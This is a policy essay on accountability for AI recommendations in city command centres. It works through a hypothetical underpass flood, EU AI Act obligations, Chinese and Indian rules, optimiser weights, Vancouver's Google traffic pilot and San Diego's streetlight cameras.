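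Software might take over part of the call. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial recognised more than 90% of the flagged arrests but began compression instructions in fewer than two-thirds, so the larger gap came after recognition. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that an AI instructor outperformed dispatchers in every comparison based on recorded emergency calls. Only a trial with live calls could show whether panicking callers would follow the AI's instructions.

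Letting software act before a person reviews its decision suits decisions that are urgent, easy to reverse and do little harm if wrong. The software also needs a limit on how much it can do before that review, because a fault in automatic control can close 30 roads as easily as one. Sounding a hillside evacuation siren is urgent but hard to reverse, since every false alarm makes the next evacuation less likely to succeed. Officials could have a fixed time to decide whether to sound it, after which it sounds unless one of them has objected.

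## Who sets the goals, and who answers for the decision?

Software that closes a road automatically does so at a threshold that a person chose, such as a water depth or a chance of flooding. If the threshold is wrong, that person may have left the job years before the flood, and it would be much easier to hold the operator on duty responsible.

### A road that stayed open

Suppose a driver drowns in the underpass after software recommended keeping it open. An inquiry pieces together this sequence:

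| When | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | Silt covered the water gauge, which went on reporting a dry road | The drainage department, which owns the gauge |
| 14:00 | The software forecast a 12% chance of flooding, below the 20% trigger for closing the road | The vendor, whose software accepted a gauge that had stayed at zero through two storms |
| 14:05 | An operator approved the recommendation to keep the road open | The centre, which had a camera there |
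| 17:40 | A bus driver reported water to the traffic police, who didn't tell the centre | The traffic police |
| 18:10 | The operator asked the police to close the road, but the nearest officer was 25 minutes away | The traffic police |
| 18:20 | A car drove into the water | |

The city council also had a part in it. Two years earlier it had raised the trigger from 10% to 20% because drivers complained about needless closures.

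The driver might have lived if the department had cleaned the gauge, the software had flagged it, the police had passed on the call, or the council had left the trigger alone, so asking who caused the death doesn't narrow the list much. It helps more to ask who had a duty to prevent the failure, who knew about it, and how cheaply they could have fixed it. Cleaning a gauge takes a crew an hour, and checking for stuck readings takes a little programming. Posting an officer at every underpass on every wet evening would cost far more.

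The inquiry can also rerun the forecast with the correct water level. If the result is 35%, the gauge and the missing software check are why the road stayed open. If it is 14%, the road would have stayed open anyway, and the council's trigger matters more.

That trigger implies a judgement about the value of a life. If closing the road costs 10,000 in delays, then by the cost-loss rule a 20% trigger implies that closing it in a flood avoids a loss of only 50,000. But if leaving the road open kills somebody in one flood out of 30, and the city's road-safety planners value a life at 3 million, the avoided loss is at least 100,000. The trigger should then be 10% or lower, and the city would have closed the road even with the faulty 12% forecast.

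People still tend to blame the operator, because the operator's name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In this case the operator followed the rule at 14:05, and could fairly answer only for not checking the camera before 18:10.

Something similar happened in South Korea without any AI. In July 2023, 14 people died in an underpass at Osong, near the city of Cheongju, after a river broke through a temporary levee. The flood-control office had issued a warning more than four hours earlier, and about two hours before the flood it phoned the local district office, which was part of the city government. But the province managed the underpass, and nobody closed the road. A rule naming one officer who could close the road without asking anybody might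 have fixed that problem, but better forecasting would not have.

### Records of what nobody did

To rerun the forecast, the inquiry needs the model as it was that afternoon. If engineers have retrained it since, the current version may produce a different forecast. The centre should therefore keep each version, along with the readings it received, the trigger in force, and a record of who approved that trigger and when. It should also keep the recommendation as the operator saw it, a record of what the operator did, and the times of any calls to other departments.

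The clocks that record those times have to match. If the police system runs 12 minutes fast, it logs the 18:10 request to close the road at 18:22, and the request seems to have come two minutes after the car entered the water.

Leaving the road open is also a decision, but it can easily go unrecorded, because many procedures start when an operator opens a case and nobody opens a case for a road that looks dry. A centre could automatically record every forecast close to the trigger, say above half of it, and staff could add a short reason if they took no action.

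Officials should have to explain the warnings they ignored as well as those they followed. After a flood, people ask about the ignored warning, but a single case can't show whether ignoring it was reasonable. That takes a full list of ignored warnings. Suppose staff ignored 20 flood warnings in a season, and sending a crew is worthwhile only when the chance of flooding is above 20%. Their judgement was good overall if one of those sites flooded, but bad if eight did, even if nobody was hurt.

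If operators can lose their careers for ignoring an AI warning but never have to explain following one, they will tend to approve everything. A city could therefore review a random sample of followed and ignored warnings each month, before anyone knows which of them will matter in court.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on such systems, but most of those that concern command centres don't apply yet. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system a command centre uses.

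Public authorities that already have a high-risk system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A city that buys a system in November 2027 has 32 months longer to comply than a city that buys the same one in January 2028, so it is worth watching what cities buy next autumn.

The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow them can presume they comply with the law. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

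The Act lists its high-risk uses in an annex. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the list, they include safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples that can be set beside the tools in a control room:

| Tool | Treatment under the Act |
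|---|---|
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk, if the road operator is a designated critical entity |
| Traffic analysis that doesn't itself change anything | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk, on the same condition |
| Maintenance forecasts that are one safeguard among several | Not high-risk |
| Sorting emergency calls or setting dispatch priorities | High-risk |
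| Forecasting burglaries by location | Usually neither banned nor high-risk |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, from profiling alone | Banned |

The European Commission takes the view that infrastructure software is high-risk only if it is used by a critical entity, an organisation that a member state has formally designated as essential. The same adaptive traffic lights could therefore be high-risk in one city and unregulated in the next. The Commission notes that a designated operator doesn't have to tell its software supplier about its status, so residents may not be able to find out which rules apply to their junction.

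The software at the underpass would probably count as a safety component if it lowered the barrier itself. The closest example in the draft is a system that links live water levels to lock management during floods. If the underpass software only advises an operator, the draft's examples conflict. Software that recognises heavy objects on a weak bridge is high-risk, but software that warns a power-grid control room of a coming outage is not, partly because operators make the decision and a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

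That reasoning leaves out the missing warning, which killed the driver. Operators who trust a system may stop checking the camera, and then the system's failure is dangerous even though it controls nothing. The Act's definition of a safety component may cover such a system, because it also includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. The amendment of July 2026 kept that test and clarified that it applies even to software meant only for assistance or efficiency. The draft guidelines date from May, so the final version may set a different boundary. As drafted, they give cities a reason to keep a person pressing the button, even if that person checks nothing.

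The test for emergency dispatch is simpler because it doesn't depend on designation as a critical entity. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the annex covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets the priority for sending police, fire or medical crews. The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alerts and the Swedish ambulance tool would probably both qualify, but software that sorts complaints about potholes would not.

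### What a city would have to do

In the Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the provider is the one that develops it, or has it developed and puts its name on it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, a city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though such people may still miss errors. A contractor's operator who can phone the traffic police but can't get the road closed arguably lacks the necessary authority.

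The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. If a city-owned company runs the command centre and the drainage department owns the silted gauge, the company could argue that it wasn't responsible for the gauge's readings.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If an underpass floods in October, a case may not reach court until the following autumn, and by then the city could lawfully have deleted the logs. The logs also needn't name the person who approved a recommendation, except in remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A city that wants to know who made each decision will have to record more than the law requires and keep those records for longer.

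The Act gives residents less protection from infrastructure systems than from other high-risk ones. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems affect people's rights before using them, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. Neither rule covers systems for road traffic or utilities. Under the Act, a patient whose ambulance came late because software gave the call a low priority could therefore have a right to an explanation, but the drowned driver's family would not. National regulators may fine those who break the rules, but each country decides how far it will fine its public authorities.

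Language models complicate the division between provider and deployer. If a city uses a general assistant to rank emergency calls, it can become the provider and take on a provider's much longer list of duties. Under the European Union's amendment, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation and explain known failures, unless it clearly specified that customers weren't to turn the product into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the city without the supplier's help, so the city should check for one before connecting the assistant to its dispatch desk.

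### The limits on predicting crime

The ban on crime prediction is already in force, but it only prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that combines a person's profile with other evidence to estimate the risk of offending is high-risk, so the duties for high-risk systems apply to it from December 2027.

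The Act's ban doesn't usually cover forecasts for places. A map of likely burglaries doesn't assess anybody in particular, although the feedback loop between patrols and records affects the people who live in the marked areas. If police used the map as a reason to score the residents of a marked block, they would come much closer to what the Act prohibits.

None of this compensates the driver's family. They would have to claim under national negligence law or Europe's revised product liability directive, which is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective program without proving carelessness. Courts will have to decide whether a free, advisory dashboard that an engineer chose to follow could count as defective.

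### China and India

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published guidelines on large models in government, with disaster warning and emergency response among the possible uses. Under the guidelines, models have a supporting role and departments should guard against invented answers. The guidelines also call for counties to generally use models run by higher levels of government instead of building their own. This saves money, but an error in one model could reach many control rooms at once.

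The guidelines barely cover who is accountable to residents. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, has a more concrete rule that gives each AI "employee" a human guardian who is responsible for its work. Naming a guardian is a good start if that person can switch the system off and hears about its mistakes.

India has no equivalent rules for AI recommendations. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates personal data, whatever software handles it, and puts responsibility on the body that decides why and how to process the data, even if a contractor does the processing. In an Indian command centre, that could be the Smart City company, the municipal corporation or the police, depending on the camera. Most duties begin in May 2027 under the timetable the government set in November 2025. They include keeping certain logs for at least a year, twice the EU's minimum.

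Command centres get wide exceptions. The state can process personal data without consent to deliver certain benefits and services or to help people in a disaster. Most duties don't apply when data is processed to prevent or investigate crime. The central government can also exempt whole agencies on grounds such as public order.

Water levels aren't personal data, so India's data protection law wouldn't help anyone find out why a road stayed open. A resident could use the Right to Information Act to request any records the centre had kept. The data protection law removed the public-interest test from that Act's exemption for personal information. A general public-interest clause remains, but officials now have stronger grounds for withholding the name of whoever approved a decision.

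China's guidance covers the model, India's law covers the data, and Europe's rules cover the use of the system. Only the European rules come close to addressing who should have closed the road, and they may not apply at many underpasses.

### Whose minutes count

Someone chooses what the software should improve long before an operator sees a recommendation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Boston's engineers saw the effect of that choice when a proposal that helped drivers would have kept pedestrians waiting.

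Suppose a new signal plan near a station saves 900 drivers an hour four seconds each and delays 600 pedestrians by seven seconds each. If the software counts only vehicles, the plan saves 3,600 seconds an hour and is clearly good. If it counts people, with 1.3 in each car, the plan saves 4,680 seconds and adds 4,200, so it is just about worthwhile. If the city decides that a second spent standing in the rain counts double, the added delay counts as 8,400 seconds and the plan is bad. The traffic data are the same each time, but the plan stops being worthwhile once a pedestrian's second counts for more than about 1.1 times a car occupant's.

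Flood software has the same problem. Suppose a crew costs 20,000 for the night and could prevent 200,000 of damage in a wealthy street but only 50,000 in a poor one, because the cars and furniture there are cheaper. The cost-loss rule sends a crew to the wealthy street when the chance of flooding is above 10%, but to the poor one only when it is above 40%. If both have a 30% chance, only the wealthy street gets a crew. A city that counted flooded homes instead of the value of the damage would treat two streets with the same number of homes alike.

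Complaints add their own bias, because residents of some districts report problems much more readily than those of others. Researchers working with New York City's complaint line have estimated these differences from duplicate reports. Suppose duplicate reports of a flood arrive at two an hour in one district and one every three hours in another. If a typical flood lasts two hours, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−4), or 98%, in the first district and 1 − e^(−0.67), or 49%, in the second. A log with 49 floods in the first and 24 in the second therefore points to about 50 real floods in each.

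Software that follows the raw log would send two-thirds of the crews to the first district. Software set to minimise complaints would be worse, since it could meet its target by neglecting anyone who doesn't phone. The duplicate method isn't perfect, because residents may stop reporting when they see that somebody else has, but it needs only data the city already holds.

Elected officials should choose the optimiser's weights and triggers, because they can be voted out over those choices. In practice, a contractor often sets them in a settings file. A council can approve a one-page list of the weights and triggers, and see how a different weight would have changed last month's recommendations, without understanding how the optimiser works.

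### The critique of India's centres

*Command and control governance in the 100 smart cities mission in India* (Praharaj, 2025) examines investment and implementation across the 100 centres. It finds that cities using the platforms favour mobility, surveillance and utilities over social and environmental goals, and that the way they run the centres encourages greater corporate control of public affairs. Adoption varies a lot between cities, and a city's size strongly affects how well it carries out the project.

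Corporate control could grow without anyone intending it. The integrator supplies much of the staff and knows which sensors are reliable. A small city with few engineers can't easily check the integrator's work, so the company's defaults become the city's policy. If the platform comes with ready-made modules for reading number plates but none for monitoring heat in informal settlements, the centre will be better at the first task than the second.

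The findings cover what cities bought and how they organised it, but not whether residents would have been better served if each department had kept its own cameras and contractors. Separate departments also buy surveillance, and a dozen small contracts may be harder to scrutinise than one large one.

The argument for central coordination is that no department can make certain decisions well alone. When two underpasses need the only pump, somebody has to choose between them. The drainage department may know which is deeper, but the ambulance service knows which one leads to the hospital. At Osong, one organisation had the warning and another had the power to close the road. Central coordination can also help with accountability, because an inquiry can start from one log instead of five.

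A city can address much of the critique without giving up that benefit. Closing a flooded road takes a water level, the location of the nearest crew and the authority to send it, none of which requires a face or a number plate. The city can give its coordinator the power to direct departments while leaving police footage with the police and recording each request to see it. Hubballi-Dharwad's police kept their surveillance system separate from the command centre, which the auditors counted as a failure of integration. But the separation also limits who can watch residents, which is an argument for it as long as the police still report flooded roads.

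### What Vancouver agreed with Google

Vancouver joined Google's Project Green Light on 17 July 2026, in a pilot that runs to the end of 2027 and costs the city nothing, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). As in Boston, Google's recommendations are only advisory, and the city doesn't give Google its signal plans or other operational traffic data. The city can leave the pilot with 60 days' notice.

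Vancouver depends only weakly on its vendor in most ways, because the vendor gives it advice and doesn't run its equipment. If the city leaves, the timings it has adopted stay in its own controllers. Leaving is much harder when a vendor supplies the system that runs a city's equipment. The Karnataka cities were waiting for a shared platform when Cisco announced that it would stop selling part of it, and Dehradun's centre depends on one contractor for 60 months.

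The agreement is weaker on competition. Vancouver signed it without a tender because Green Light relies on Google's own Maps data and a closed machine-learning platform. Only Google can supply Green Light, as with any company's branded product, but rivals may be able to supply signal recommendations based on vehicle movements. Other firms, including INRIX, sell traffic data. A public call for information would have tested the market at little cost, even if Google had then won.

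A tender would also have required the city to write down what it wanted. Daily Hive's report links to another about a mayoral candidate's 200-million-dollar plan to coordinate signals across the city and give buses priority. Voters can debate that plan's objective, which differs from reducing stops for cars, whereas an agreement for free recommendations comes with its objective already chosen.

Google also measures the results, so after 17 months Vancouver will know how its junctions performed mainly from the company that proposed the changes, unless it collects its own data from the start. Google hasn't charged any partner city so far, but if it started charging, an engineering team that had stopped doing its own counts would find it hard to refuse to pay. The city could protect itself by continuing to count traffic at a few junctions and keeping a copy of each recommendation with its engineers'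 reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

A city that keeps full control also keeps the responsibility. If an engineer accepts a recommended change that leaves too little time to cross and a pedestrian is hurt, the city is responsible because it made the change. The recommendation was the reason for the change, but checking the crossing time was the engineer's job.

### San Diego's streetlights

A sensor network can end up with a purpose that nobody had debated, as happened in San Diego, California. In 2016 the city council approved a project to replace old streetlights and fit several thousand with sensors. The city presented it as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The sensors included cameras, and in 2018 detectives investigating a killing downtown realised that one might have recorded it. Police later used footage from the cameras in hundreds of cases, and many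 residents learned about the cameras only in 2019.

The police had a reasonable argument for using the streetlight footage. The streetlights overwrote it after a few days, detectives looked at it only after a crime, and it could clear a suspect as well as convict one. But the council had approved the sensors for monitoring traffic and parking, so nobody had consulted the residents of the streets with the most cameras. Police also used the footage to investigate people at the 2020 protests against police violence.

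In September 2020 the mayor ordered the network switched off until the city had rules for it. This was difficult because the cameras shared a power supply with the lights. The original contract could have specified a separate switch for the cameras at little cost.

The council adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2022. City departments must publish a policy for each surveillance technology and a report on its likely effects. A privacy board of residents and experts reviews both, and the council votes. In 2023 the police asked for 500 streetlight cameras with number-plate readers. The privacy board recommended against them, and the council approved them anyway. Because of the ordinance, elected members this time had to vote in public on police use of the cameras.

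European law would cover only some of this reuse. Once the high-risk duties apply, police searching recorded footage for a known suspect's face will generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours of starting. According to the European Commission, running facial recognition on everyone in a city centre over a weekend, with no particular suspect, is never allowed. Camera software that judges whether a crowd's mood is turning aggressive counts as emotion recognition and is high-risk. But following a suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline isn't biometric tracking, so a network like San Diego's could follow somebody across the city this way without triggering those rules.

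Traffic sensors are safest when they keep only the data that traffic engineers need. If a sensor counts cars and discards the images within seconds, the police can learn little from it. But the city also can't check later whether a road was already flooded when an operator left it open. A city that wants to investigate its own decisions therefore has to keep some footage and decide beforehand who may request it.
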